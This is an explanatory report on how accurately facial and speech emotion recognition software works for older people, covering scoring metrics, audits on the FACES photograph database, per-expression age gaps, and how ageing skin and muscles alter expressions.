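# How well facial and speech emotion recognition works for older people, and why accuracy varies with age, accent and culture

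## What emotion recognition systems do and how they are scored

Emotion recognition software assigns an emotion to a person's face or voice. Facial expression recognition (FER) uses photographs and video, while speech emotion recognition (SER) uses the sound of a recorded voice and sometimes the words. Most FER systems build on the psychologist Paul Ekman's claim that people in all cultures recognise six basic expressions: happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust. Psychologists still dispute that claim and how much a face reveals about feeling (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly*). Developers train these systems mainly on younger adults, and few studies check how well they work for older ones. Studies set the starting age for "older" differently, usually at 60, 65 or 69.

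Older people meet the software in care homes, in companion robots, in virtual coaches that lead memory exercises or talk about diet, and in clinical monitoring for low mood or cognitive decline. Much of this is still research. The same review covered 31 deep-learning studies on older people from the past decade and found little use outside the laboratory. One product in daily use is Navel, a 72-centimetre talking robot from a Munich start-up. According to heise online's *Soon 100 social robots from Navel Robotics in use*, the company was due to deliver its 100th robot in March 2026 and counted 100 in daily use in residential care. Worldcrunch reported that an algorithm in the robot analyses residents' facial expressions to gauge their emotions, although the EU's AI Act restricts emotion recognition in workplaces, including care homes. Michael Klipker, executive assistant at one of the German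 facilities, told the magazine that Navel was for now "still a very expensive entertainment device". Neither article gives an accuracy figure for the emotion reading. In October 2025 the US medical device regulator, the FDA (2025), classified a related product, PainChek Adult, which scores pain but not emotion, as pain assessment software for adults who cannot communicate.

### From a photograph to a label

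Before software can judge the expression in a portrait, it has to find the face. *Faces or Models?* (Wang, 2026) describes a typical preparation. A detector draws a box round the face, then the program rotates the picture until the eyes are level, crops it to a square and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. *Bridging the gap in FER* (Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues, 2025) uses a different detector, and also converts the image to greyscale and stretches its contrast.

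Two studies can report quite different accuracy for the same model because one of them cropped the faces more loosely. Wang tested five published models, three trained on RAF-DB, a set of about 30,000 internet photographs, and two on the much larger AffectNet. Leaving a margin round the face of 0.3 of the detected box, instead of none, lowered the RAF-DB models' accuracy on young faces by 26 to 44 percentage points, and two of them stopped recognising happiness altogether. The AffectNet models' accuracy changed by about 5 points.

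The program next turns the cropped image into features, which are numbers that describe the face. Older systems used features that people had designed, such as landmarks and action units. Landmarks are points at fixed places on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and a common scheme has 68 of them. Wang built one classifier from landmarks alone. It lined up each expressive photograph with a neutral photograph of the same person and measured how far every point had moved, in units of the distance between the eyes. This removes the effects of the person's identity and the tilt of the head. Action units are numbered codes for single facial movements, such as 45 for a blink.

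Most current systems use features that a neural network learns in training. The network is usually trained on another task first. All five of Wang's models were first trained for face recognition, which means telling one person from another, and then on expressions. Two of the five share a design called POSTER++, which combines landmarks with the face's appearance. In *Exploring Emotion Expression Recognition in Older Adults Interacting with a Virtual Coach*, Palmero, deVelasco and colleagues (2023) started with a network trained to classify ordinary photographs and retrained its last layers on faces. The retrained network represents each face as 256 numbers.

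The final classification layer multiplies the features by weights and adds them up into one score per emotion. A function called softmax then converts the scores z into shares that sum to one:

p(emotion k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Softmax converts scores of 2 for happy, 1 for neutral and 0 for sad into shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output is "happy" with a confidence of 0.67. Softmax cannot return "none of these", so every face gets a label from the list. The choice of labels also affects the score. Wang's test photographs show six expressions, but the models have a seventh output, surprise. The main score counts each "surprise" as an error. Human raters did not have surprise as an option, so Wang ignored that output when comparing the models with them.

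A newer approach uses general-purpose models that accept both images and text, instead of a purpose-built classifier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave 20 of these models a prompt containing a face and a list of candidate emotions.

### From a recording to a label

Researchers have to decide where each clip in a recording begins and ends. Palmero and colleagues recorded older people in Spain, France and Norway talking to a virtual coach that a hidden person operated. They cut the speech into three-second segments, with a new segment starting every second. They labelled a segment with an emotion if that emotion filled enough of it, and otherwise discarded the segment. In *THERADIA WoZ*, a French collection of recordings of older adults doing memory and attention exercises, Fournier, Alisamir and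 colleagues (2024) instead cut at the pauses people make for breath, so that each piece held a complete statement. The pieces last about nine seconds on average.

Hand-designed voice features include pitch, loudness, speaking rate and how energy is spread across low and high frequencies. Two others, jitter and shimmer, measure tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness, respectively, from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. The program measures these features over very short slices of the clip, then summarises them with means, standard deviations and quartiles.

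Learned features come from large pretrained speech models. WavLM learned from 94,000 hours of speech by filling in masked stretches (*Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction*, 2026). Another model, emotion2vec, learned the same way from emotional speech and was then trained on emotion labels. In the virtual coach, WavLM produces a row of 1,024 numbers for every fiftieth of a second, or 150 rows for a three-second segment. The program averages these into one row, which a small network turns into scores for calm, pleased and puzzled. WavLM was trained only on English speech, but the people talking to the coach spoke Spanish, French and Norwegian.

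Learned features also contain information unrelated to tone of voice, such as who is speaking and what they say. A classifier that relies on this information may fail on new speakers or new sentences. According to *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026), a model that used only the transcripts beat every speech system on MELD, a set of dialogue from a television series, but fell far behind them on IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations. A good score on MELD is therefore weak evidence that software can detect distress in a care home resident's voice.

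### What the output describes

Emotion recognition systems most commonly output emotion categories, and the list varies with the purpose. The 2025 challenge described in *MATER* (2025) had eight: anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. Palmero and colleagues chose labels like "puzzled" because people talking to a machine about their diet show little contempt or fear.

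Other systems rate emotion on scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant and arousal from calm to excited. Some researchers add dominance, the sense of being in control. The 2025 challenge used seven-point scales for all three. Scales can record slight changes that categories would miss, but valence and arousal alone can't separate some emotions. Fear and anger, for example, are both unpleasant and highly aroused, so they get similar ratings.

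Appraisal dimensions are intended to separate emotions that have similar valence and arousal. They describe how a person evaluates an event, and in appraisal theories emotions arise from this evaluation. *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition* (Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues, 2026) uses five: novelty (predictable to unexpected), intrinsic pleasantness, goal conduciveness (whether events go the way the person wishes), coping (whether the person can deal with the situation) and arousal. A frightened person and an angry one may differ on coping even when their valence and arousal are the same.

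Whatever a system outputs, someone has to supply the reference label, the answer that counts as correct. A posed expression is one that a person makes on request. FACES, the database behind Wang's tests, holds 2,052 photographs of 171 adults who each posed six expressions twice. The reference label is the expression the photographer asked for, whatever the person felt. Spontaneous expressions, which arise without a request, are usually weaker and harder to distinguish from similar ones, and in video the movements of speech can be mistaken for emotion. Accuracy on posed photographs therefore does not carry over to conversation.

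Spontaneous recordings raise a further problem because nobody asked the person to show a particular emotion. Annotators watch or listen and write down the emotion they think the person shows, which is called perceived emotion. Almost none of these data sets measure felt emotion, which is what the person experiences. The labels also depend on whether annotators see or hear the person. In the virtual coach recordings, one group listened to the sound and another watched the video with the sound off. The viewers rated the face as neutral in about seven in ten of the Spanish segments that listeners called pleased.

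Annotators also often disagree. In the 2025 challenge, at least five annotators labelled each podcast clip, and the organisers excluded clips from the test if the annotators did not agree (*Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, 2025). The published scores therefore cover the easier clips, while a system used in a care home would also have to classify ambiguous ones.

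### How researchers score a system

Accuracy is the share of a system's labels that match the reference labels. It is misleading when one emotion is much more common than the others, as neutral nearly always is in ordinary life. Suppose that of 100 voice clips, 90 are neutral, 6 are happy and 4 are sad. System A labels every clip neutral. System B correctly labels 72 neutral clips, 4 happy clips and 3 sad clips. It mislabels 9 neutral clips as happy and 9 as sad, and labels the remaining 2 happy clips and 1 sad clip neutral.

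| | System A (always neutral) | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 79% |
| Recall, neutral | 100% | 80% |
| Recall, happy | 0% | 67% |
| Recall, sad | 0% | 75% |
| Unweighted average recall | 33% | 74% |
| Macro F1 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Recall is the share of true cases of one emotion that the system finds. Unweighted average recall is the plain mean of the recalls, so 4 sad clips count as much as 90 neutral ones. With three categories, a system that always gives the same answer scores 33%, as does random guessing on average. This measure is not always reported under its own name. Palmero and colleagues report an "accuracy" of about 68% for emotion in the voice, which is an unweighted average recall over three categories. Calm made up around 95% of the labelled speech in their recordings, so a system that labelled everything calm would have scored about 95%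 on ordinary accuracy.

Unweighted average recall has a blind spot of its own, which is false alarms. System B labels 12 clips sad, and only 3 of them are. The share of a system's "sad" labels that are right is its precision, here 25%, and staff who received those 12 alerts would soon learn to ignore them. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For B's sad clips, that gives 0.375. Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the emotions' F1 scores. Weighted F1 weights each emotion's score by its number of clips, which brings back the original problem, and the useless system in the table scores highest.

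In tests by Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o behaved much like system A, as it tended to answer "neutral" when a photograph was blurry. On one of the four image collections, it reached 35% accuracy but an F1 of under 7 out of 100. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash had the best overall accuracy of the 20 models, 62%, and an F1 of 45. It did well on happiness and poorly on contempt, which is rare.

The age gap is a system's accuracy on older people minus its accuracy on younger people, in percentage points. It is the figure that matters most for older people. A system with 80% accuracy on younger people and 68% on older people has an age gap of −12. The gap can also be calculated from recall or F1, and the results can differ because a system may lose nearly all of its accuracy on a single expression.

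Scales need another measure, because a rating of 4 where the annotators gave 5 is a smaller mistake than a rating of 1. The usual one is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) gives it as

CCC = 2ρσ_xσ_y / (σ_x² + σ_y² + (μ_x − μ_y)²)

where ρ is the ordinary correlation between the system's ratings x and the annotators' ratings y, σ is the standard deviation of each and μ the mean. A value of 1 means the two sets are identical. Ordinary correlation ignores a constant error and the CCC does not. Suppose a system follows the annotators perfectly but rates every voice one point too low, and both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is still 1, while the CCC drops to 2/3. An error of this sort could easily affect one age group and spare another, if software took quieter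 voices for calmer ones.

The last measure, calibration, compares a system's stated confidence with its accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, labels with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort the labels into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, giving fuller bins more weight. Suppose a system labels 60 faces with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 right, then labels 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right. The first bin holds 60% of the labels and is off by 0.15, and the second is off by 0, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. On young faces, Wang's three RAF-DB models had errors between 0.10 and 0.20, and the two AffectNet models had errors of 0.06 or less. Care software that raises an alert only above a set confidence depends on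 calibration as much as on accuracy.

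## Accuracy on photographs of older faces

Most measurements of accuracy on older faces come from one set of photographs, the FACES database, which the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin released in 2010. It has photographs of 58 young adults aged 19 to 31, 56 middle-aged adults aged 39 to 55 and 57 older adults aged 69 to 80. Each of the 171 people posed anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral face. The lighting, background and head position are the same throughout, so differences in how the photographs were taken are unlikely to explain any lower score that software gets on the older group.

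Few other collections could be used in the same way. AffectNet, the larger of the two internet collections behind Wang's models, has no age labels and few older faces. Gaya-Morey and colleagues searched for databases of still photographs taken in controlled settings and found five suitable ones of younger adults, but only FACES for people over 60. They rejected Lifespan, another database, because it had only 12 angry and 9 sad faces of older people, and none showing disgust or fear.

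Wang notes that only six of the 31 studies in the 2025 systematic review examined whether age affects performance.

FACES has no photographs of surprise and none of people over 80, although many care home residents are older than that. All its pictures come from one institute, so they can't be used to test whether accuracy on older people differs between countries. Its expressions are posed, so the software probably scores higher on them than it would on natural ones.

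### Four commercial systems in 2019 and 2020

The first audit to use FACES in this way, *Age Bias in Emotion Detection* (Kim, Bryant and colleagues, 2021), is now mainly of historical interest. It tested four commercial services on the photographs: Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Microsoft Face and Sighthound. Other companies can build such services into their products without seeing how they work. Sighthound (2017) launched its emotion recogniser with the claim that it was the most accurate in the world.

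Kim and colleagues could not see how the services worked internally either. They recorded the emotion each service returned with the highest confidence and matched each company's labels to those of FACES, so that Amazon's "happy" counted as "happiness". They ran the test in 2019 and again in 2020, after the companies had updated their software.

All four services were most accurate on young adults and least accurate on older adults, and none exceeded 68% mean accuracy on the older group. Microsoft did best on young faces and Amazon on middle-aged and older ones, though by small margins. Precision was also lowest for older faces. Kim and colleagues also scored men and women separately and found that gender did not explain the difference between the age groups. Gaya-Morey and colleagues report that angry and neutral faces were among the worst affected.

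The audit compares the software's 68% accuracy with that of human judges, who were at least 95% accurate. This comparison probably makes the software look worse than it was, because in the ratings that Wang took from FACES, people chose the intended expression for only 76% of the photographs of older faces. The audit also doesn't show how accurate the same companies' current products are.

### Five open models in 2026

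Wang's study tested publicly available models of three designs on the same photographs. QCS, the largest at 82.9 million parameters, trains on four photographs at a time, two showing one expression and two showing another, to learn what photographs of the same expression have in common. POSTER++ has 58.3 million parameters. NLA has 11.7 million and, during training, gives less weight to photographs whose labels look doubtful.

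Wang tested QCS and POSTER++ in two versions each, one trained on RAF-DB and one on AffectNet, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the design from that of the training photographs. The test included NLA only in its RAF-DB version. Wang did not adapt any of the models to FACES before the test, and a care provider that installed them as released would also use them without adapting them.

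| Model | Training photographs | Young (19–31) | Middle-aged (39–55) | Older (69–80) | Age gap, points | 95% interval of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCS | AffectNet | 92.0% | 84.8% | 78.2% | −13.7 | −18.1 to −9.5 |
| POSTER++ | AffectNet | 89.2% | 82.4% | 77.5% | −11.7 | −16.1 to −7.4 |
| QCS | RAF-DB | 77.7% | 68.6% | 62.6% | −15.2 | −19.7 to −10.6 |
| POSTER++ | RAF-DB | 74.3% | 67.3% | 60.7% | −13.6 | −17.7 to −9.6 |
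| NLA | RAF-DB | 61.5% | 55.8% | 46.8% | −14.7 | −19.4 to −9.9 |

Every model was less accurate on older faces, by 11.7 to 15.2 points. The intervals are wide because there are only 57 older people. Wang computed them by repeatedly resampling people rather than photographs, since twelve photographs of the same person are not independent. All five intervals exclude zero, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance in who was photographed. They also overlap heavily, so we can't tell from the table which model has the smallest gap.

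Accuracy starts to fall before old age. For people aged 39 to 55, it is 6 to 9 points lower than for young adults, which for most of the models is about half of the total drop between young and old. A study that pools everyone under 60 into one "adult" group will therefore show a smaller gap than one that compares the old with the young.

The relative size of a model's age gap also depends on whether it is measured by accuracy or by errors. NLA loses almost a quarter of its accuracy between the young and the older group, while the AffectNet models lose about a seventh. But the error rate of QCS trained on AffectNet nearly triples, from 8% on young faces to 22% on older ones, while NLA's rises from 38.5% to 53.2%, less than one and a half times as high. Someone used to the better model's low error rate on younger people would therefore be more surprised by its mistakes on older ones.

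The level of accuracy depended far more on the training photographs than on the model's design. On older faces, QCS and POSTER++ scored 15 to 17 points higher when trained on AffectNet than when trained on RAF-DB, while the two designs differed by less than 2 points when trained on the same photographs. The best of these models reached 78% on the older group, 10 points above the ceiling that Kim and colleagues found in 2019 and 2020, but all three RAF-DB models fell below it.

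The version of QCS trained on AffectNet is more accurate on FACES at every age than the version trained on RAF-DB, even though its published benchmark accuracy is lower (67.9% on AffectNet, against 92.5% on RAF-DB). A buyer who compared only the published scores could easily choose the wrong version. Developers take a benchmark's test photographs from the same collection as its training photographs, so a high score shows that a model handles that collection well, and some collections are easier than others.

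Wang then checked several other explanations for the gap:

- Size and design: the gaps of the three RAF-DB models differed by no more than about 1.5 points, although the largest model has seven times as many parameters as the smallest.
- Image quality: adjusting for brightness, contrast, colour and face size left the gap in place. Splitting the photographs into thirds by each quality measure also left a gap of 9 to 20 points in every third.
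- Finding and cropping the face: the detector found all 2,052 faces. Cropping changed the overall accuracy of the RAF-DB models greatly, but the gap averaged over the five models stayed between 12 and 14 points at every margin.

Wang left one standard quality measure, sharpness, out of the adjustment. The usual blur test measures fine detail, including wrinkles, so the older faces scored 90% higher for sharpness than the young ones. A developer who used this measure to filter out poor photographs would unknowingly be selecting partly by age.

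Part of the gap comes from the photographs themselves, since human raters also did worse on the older faces, by 8.6 points. But most of the gap disappeared when Wang refitted only each network's final layer on older faces, which is evidence against the idea that older faces simply carry too little information. All five models were first trained for face recognition on the same collection, MS-Celeb-1M. Wang could not rule out that this shared training adds to the gap or hides some of it, and the possibility remains untested.

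### Errors on particular expressions

The loss of accuracy on older faces varies widely across the six expressions, which an average doesn't show. The AffectNet version of QCS recognised 94.8% of young neutral faces and 32.5% of older ones. POSTER++ recognised 90.5% and 29.8%. There are about 114 neutral photographs of older people, so the two models labelled 37 and 34 of them correctly. They labelled most of the others as sad or angry, in roughly equal numbers. They mislabelled more than half of the older neutral faces that at least 90% of human raters had labelled correctly.

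The RAF-DB models made different errors. They lost between 5 and 14 points on neutral faces, but they missed many more of older people's expressions of fear, disgust and anger. All the models made very few errors on happy faces at any age. The table below gives the age gap in recall for each expression, averaged over models trained on the same photographs. It ignores the "surprise" output, and leaving it out changes the results mainly for fear.

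| Expression | AffectNet models, points | RAF-DB models, points |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −60.7 | −9.7 |
| Happiness | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Sadness | −10.5 | −1.3 |
| Anger | +2.2 | −18.7 |
| Fear | 0.0 | −37.3 |
| Disgust | −1.3 | −30.5 |
| All six | −11.7 | −16.3 |

Neutral faces account for about 10 points of the AffectNet models' 11.7-point average gap. If Wang had tested only the five emotional expressions, as an evaluator who doesn't count neutral as an emotion might, the gap would have been about 2 points and these models would have looked almost fair. Fear, disgust and anger account for about 14 points of the RAF-DB models' 16.3-point gap, so those models would look much better in a test of only happy, sad and neutral faces.

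False alarms and missed emotions have different consequences in care. Suppose that software based on the AffectNet version of QCS makes 100 checks of older residents' faces, which look neutral in 90 checks and sad in 10. If the error rates from FACES carry over, the software labels 27 of the neutral faces as sad and another 28 as angry. Even if it finds all 10 sad faces, only 10 of its 37 "sad" labels are right, a precision of 27%. Staff would be responding mostly to residents whose faces are neutral. Software based on a RAF-DB model would produce fewer of these false alarms but could miss a frightened or angry resident, so neither version is safer for every purpose.

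Gaya-Morey and colleagues found the same problem with neutral faces in three quite different networks. MobileNetV3 is small enough for a phone, while Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt have about 88 million parameters each. The researchers trained each network five times on different portions of 257,168 photographs from AffectNet and averaged the results. They scored the networks by macro F1, excluding the emotion surprise.

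MobileNetV3 scored 0.83 on adults aged 18 to 59 and 0.73 on older people. Swin Transformer scored 0.83 and 0.75, and ConvNeXt 0.84 and 0.75. These gaps, of 7 to 10 points, look smaller than Wang's, but the comparison groups differ. Pooling Wang's young and middle-aged adults shrinks the gaps of the two AffectNet models to about 10 and 8 points, in line with the 2025 results. Some of Gaya-Morey and colleagues' gap could also reflect differences between databases, because their older faces all come from FACES and their adult faces come from five databases.

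The F1 score for neutral fell sharply in the older group for all three networks, which confused neutral with sadness and anger. The score for sadness also fell, because the networks often labelled sad faces as disgusted, an error that was much rarer at other ages. Scores for anger, disgust and happiness changed by less than 0.1 across the age groups. Wang's AffectNet models showed a similar pattern, so five networks of different designs, all trained on AffectNet, do poorly on older neutral faces. However, the evidence all comes from the same 57 older people, and a second set of faces would make it much stronger.

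Fear was the only expression whose recognition improved with age. Gaya-Morey and colleagues attribute this to less confusion with surprise. Some of the improvement may come from the test itself, because FACES has no surprised older faces for a network to mislabel as fear, and this raises the network's precision for fear.

The researchers computed heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced the networks' choice of each label. The most influential areas were the forehead and the edges of the mouth for happiness, and the nose and the whole mouth for disgust. The areas for sadness, anger and neutral overlapped, mainly at the forehead, the corners of the lips and the eyes. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suggest that this overlap makes the three expressions easy to confuse once ageing changes the same areas. The heatmaps are consistent with that explanation but do not test it.

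### Confidence on older faces

Software could partly make up for lower accuracy by reporting lower confidence, so that staff knew when to look for themselves. But the confidence of Wang's three RAF-DB models became less reliable with age, with expected calibration error rising from 0.10 to 0.18 for QCS, from 0.19 to 0.30 for POSTER++ and from 0.20 to 0.33 for NLA. NLA is right about 47% of the time on older faces. If its calibration error is all overconfidence, the usual direction of error for such networks, its average confidence on those faces is around 80%.

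The AffectNet models had calibration errors of only 0.03 to 0.06 at every age, but on a test in which one photograph in six was neutral. Neutral faces are much more common in ordinary life, and among older faces they are the ones these models get wrong. In everyday use, a "sad" label with a confidence of 0.8 would therefore probably be right less than 80% of the time. A care provider would have to check calibration on its own residents, with the mix of expressions they show from day to day.

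The models also agreed with one another less on older faces. Wang measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if the models always give the same label and 0 if they agree only as often as chance. Kappa fell from 0.69 on young faces to 0.61 on middle-aged faces and 0.54 on older ones. Two care homes using different software would therefore get conflicting readings more often for a 75-year-old resident than for a 25-year-old visitor.

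### Photographs from the internet

Everyday photographs would be a useful check on studio results, but they rarely come with the person's age. Gao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Aging Bias in Facial Expression Recognition through Subgroup-Aware Data Augmentation*, therefore trained a separate network to estimate age from the face. They then trained ResNet-50, a common image network, to recognise expressions, using 15,000 AffectNet photographs with the collection's natural mix of ages, and measured its accuracy on photographs it had not seen.

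| Estimated age | Accuracy | Standard deviation over five runs, points |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | 67.7% | 0.8 |
| 18–39 | 69.0% | 0.8 |
| 40–64 | 67.4% | 2.0 |
| 65–84 | 61.5% | 1.5 |
| 85 and over | 64.9% | 14.0 |

Accuracy at 65 to 84 was 7.5 points lower than at 18 to 39, which is the best evidence here that the age gap is not specific to FACES. Accuracy fell less for the middle-aged group than it did for Wang's. The figure for the oldest group is very unreliable because people estimated to be 85 or over made up only 0.3% of the sample. That is about 45 photographs, or about nine for each of the five test runs.

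The size of the gap is uncertain for two reasons. First, the ages were estimated, with an average error of 7 years, and the estimates tended to be slightly too low for people over 50. Some people over 65 will therefore have been placed in the middle-aged group, which may have narrowed the gap. Lian and Celiktutan (2025), in *A Feature-level Bias Evaluation Framework for Facial Expression Recognition Models*, warn that estimated labels may distort measurements of bias. Second, internet photographs show mostly happy and neutral faces, so ordinary accuracy depends largely on those two expressions. It could differ between age groups simply because one group smiles more in its photographs.

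In another test, Gao and colleagues trained a network on RAF-DB, and it reached 100% accuracy on happy faces aged 65 to 84. The test set contained only a handful of such faces, and above the age of 64 it had no photographs of any expression except happiness and sadness. Gao and colleagues call the 100% unreliable. A figure like this could mislead buyers even if a supplier reports it truthfully, so a buyer needs to ask how many older people it is based on and which expressions they showed.

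For general-purpose models that accept both images and text, the closest evidence comes from the test by Zhang and colleagues. Its best score, 62%, combines all the faces, so we can't tell from it whether accuracy varies with age. GPT-4o tends to answer "neutral", which is the opposite of the errors made by Wang's AffectNet models. If it did the same with older faces, it would miss distress more often than it would report distress that wasn't there. Running these models on FACES, with the neutral photographs included and the scores separated by age and expression, would be an inexpensive way to find out.

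## How ageing changes facial expressions

People also misread older faces more often than young ones, so part of the software's age gap in accuracy probably comes from the faces themselves. Age-related changes in skin, fat, bone and muscle can make a face look emotional when the person feels nothing in particular, and can make a real expression harder to see. Researchers disagree about whether the folds in the skin or the muscles underneath matter more.

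### What changes in an older face

Fine lines start to appear in the early twenties, often across the forehead or between the eyebrows. Later the skin loses elasticity, and the face loses volume as the bone supporting it changes. Women tend to develop more and deeper wrinkles around the mouth than men because their skin there has fewer oil glands, sweat glands and blood vessels, according to *Through a glass darkly* (Freudenberg, Adams and colleagues, 2015).

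Some marks of ageing resemble expressions. Lowering the brows in anger makes vertical lines between them, so someone who has those lines permanently can look angry at rest. Mouth corners that turn down with age can look sad, according to *Facial age affects emotional expression decoding*, a review of research on how people read older faces (Fölster, Hess and Werheid, 2014). Fear is less easily confused with ageing, because it shows mainly in wide-open eyes and an open mouth.

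Permanent folds can also hide an expression. A frown adds lines to a young forehead but makes much less difference to one that already has them.

Muscle control also changes with age. In an experiment that Fölster and colleagues describe, Levenson and others told 20 older and 62 younger adults which facial muscles to move, one after another, to build up an expression. The older adults did worse. If some muscles move too little and others move as well, the face can show a mixture of two expressions.

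A person's emotional habits may also leave marks on the face. Malatesta and colleagues showed photographs of 14 older people to 30 young adults, and the emotions the viewers saw in the neutral faces matched those that dominated the older people's personalities. The sample was very small, and in 2014 Fölster and colleagues knew of no replication.

### Neutral faces that look emotional

Freudenberg and colleagues asked 45 people, mostly students, to rate 36 neutral photographs of young and older people from the FACES database. They rated each face for seven emotions on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very intense"). The average rating was 0.92 for older faces and 0.77 for young ones. The difference was larger for anger (1.28 against 0.85) and happiness (0.68 against 0.28). For sadness, the difference depended on the sex of the person pictured, and raters saw less sadness in older women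 than in young women.

Raters' expectation that old people are bad-tempered is probably not the only reason they found the older faces less neutral. Freudenberg and colleagues tested this by running the same photographs through CERT, a program that measures action units and estimates the probability of each emotion. CERT also scored the older faces as less neutral, and as more likely to show disgust, sadness or happiness. The raters and the program did not agree on every emotion, though, and only the raters saw more anger in the older faces.

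These misreadings also affect how easily people spot a real emotion. In a further experiment, 43 people searched for the one emotional face among nine faces of the same sex and age group. They took 2.6 seconds on average to find an angry young man and 3.7 seconds to find an angry older man. Happy faces took about 1.6 seconds at either age, probably because an open smile stands out whatever the skin looks like. Accuracy was 98% overall, so the difficulty mainly slowed people down. However, the photographs showed strong, posed expressions.

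### Wrinkles or muscles

Grondhuis, Jimmy and colleagues (2021), in *Having Difficulties Reading the Facial Expression of Older Individuals?*, tried to separate the effects of skin changes from those of muscle movement by editing photographs. They chose 20 young and 20 older people from FACES, each showing anger, fear, disgust, sadness and a neutral face. They used the phone app FaceApp to make the young faces look old and the older faces look young. The researchers assumed that this changed the skin but not the position of the brows, eyelids and lips, and so preserved the effects of muscle movement. Twenty-eight students saw all 400 original and edited pictures in random order and had four seconds to choose one of five labels for each.

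The researchers report results as odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A person who is right 86% of the time has odds of about 6 to 1. The middle column of the table comes from their full statistical model, which allows for differences between expressions. The last column converts the odds from their simpler model into percentages.

| Photographs | Odds of a correct answer, compared with young faces | Approximate share correct |
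|---|---|---|
| Young faces | – | 86% |
| Young faces made to look old | −16.2% | 84% |
| Older faces | −50.9% | 76% |
| Older faces made to look young | −74.8% | 64% |

Grondhuis and colleagues concluded that wrinkles make older people's expressions harder to recognise, but that weakened facial muscles matter much more. Adding wrinkles to young faces did not cause most of the difficulty, and removing them from older faces did not eliminate it.

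This conclusion assumes that the filter changed only the skin, and the last row of the table gives reason to doubt that. Older faces given younger skin were much harder to read than the originals, when they should have been at least as easy, perhaps because the filter smoothed away lines that belonged to the expression. The ageing filter may also have added milder folds than real ageing does, in which case 16.2% understates the effect of wrinkles. The experiment did not measure any muscles or include happy faces, and all the people in the photographs were white.

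Another experiment suggests the opposite. Hess and colleagues, whose work Fölster and colleagues summarise, digitally gave young and old faces identical expressions of happiness, anger and sadness. Sixty-five young adults rated the older faces lower on the intended emotion and higher on the others. Because the expressions were identical, muscles cannot explain the difference, so folds in the skin are enough to make a face harder to read. Grondhuis and colleagues' own data show a small effect of the same kind. How much muscles add is less certain, because both experiments used edited pictures.

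### Whether older people show less emotion

*Changes in Computer-Analyzed Facial Expressions with Age* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2021) found that older people's expressions tended to measure as stronger than younger people's, although they should measure as weaker if muscles weaken with age. The researchers filmed 113 Koreans aged 18 to 39 and 56 aged 62 to 84, who looked at photographs of six emotions and a neutral face and then held each expression for 15 seconds. OpenFace, a free program, scored the intensity of 18 action units in every frame, and the researchers kept the highest score for each.

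The two age groups differed reliably on 24 combinations of action unit and expression. Older adults scored higher on 20 of them and lower on the other four, which all involved blinking. The table gives the average scores for four units.

| Action unit | Neutral, younger | Neutral, older | Angry, younger | Angry, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheek raiser | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 1.36 |
| Upper lip raiser | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.25 |
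| Lip corner puller | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 1.23 |
| Dimpler | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 1.12 |

None of the 24 differences is in an action unit that defines the posed expression, although Ko and colleagues describe them as stronger expressions. In their scheme, anger consists of lowered brows, raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips. The older adults' extra activity was in the cheeks, the upper lip and the corners of the mouth. The cheek raiser and lip corner puller together define happiness in the scheme, so an older person's angry face contained more of a smile. Such a face would be less clear to an observer or a classifier, even though its action units score higher.

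Much of the extra activity was also present in the neutral face. The older group scored 0.57 higher on the upper lip raiser for fear and 0.54 higher for the neutral face, so nearly all of the difference for fear was there at rest. For anger the difference was 0.82, and about a third of that appeared only when people posed. Ko and colleagues suggest that older people exaggerate negative expressions because they have trouble telling weak ones apart. They also note that the loss of fat under the skin sharpens the contours round the nose and mouth, which could raise the scores without any movement.

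OpenFace works from images, so it can't easily tell a skin fold from a muscle contraction. Electrodes on the skin can, because they pick up the muscle's electrical activity. Okamoto, Adachi and Mizukami (2026), in *Comparison of facial muscle activity between younger and older Japanese adults*, recorded nine facial muscles in 23 older people (average age 72.5) and 20 younger people (average age 21). The older group had more activity in seven of the nine muscles when participants kept a relaxed, neutral face, but less activity in seven of the nine when they made specific movements as hard as they could.

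The result for the hard movements needs some care because Okamoto and colleagues divided each person's activity by that person's resting level, so a higher resting level lowers the score. A muscle that reaches 10 units scores 10 if it rests at 1 unit and 5 if it rests at 2. The forehead muscle is the best check because its resting level did not differ reliably between the groups. Younger people raised its activity to about 10 times the resting level and older people to 4.6 times. An earlier electrode study by Cotofana and colleagues found no age difference at rest and a reliable loss with age only in the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth. The evidence for weaker deliberate movement is therefore better than the evidence for a more active resting face.

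Ko's high scores are compatible with the claim that older people express less. An older face at rest has more folds and possibly more muscle tension, so software that rates a single image gives it a higher expression score. Older people's deliberate expressions involve smaller, less precise movements, so software that measured only the change from a neutral face would give them lower scores.

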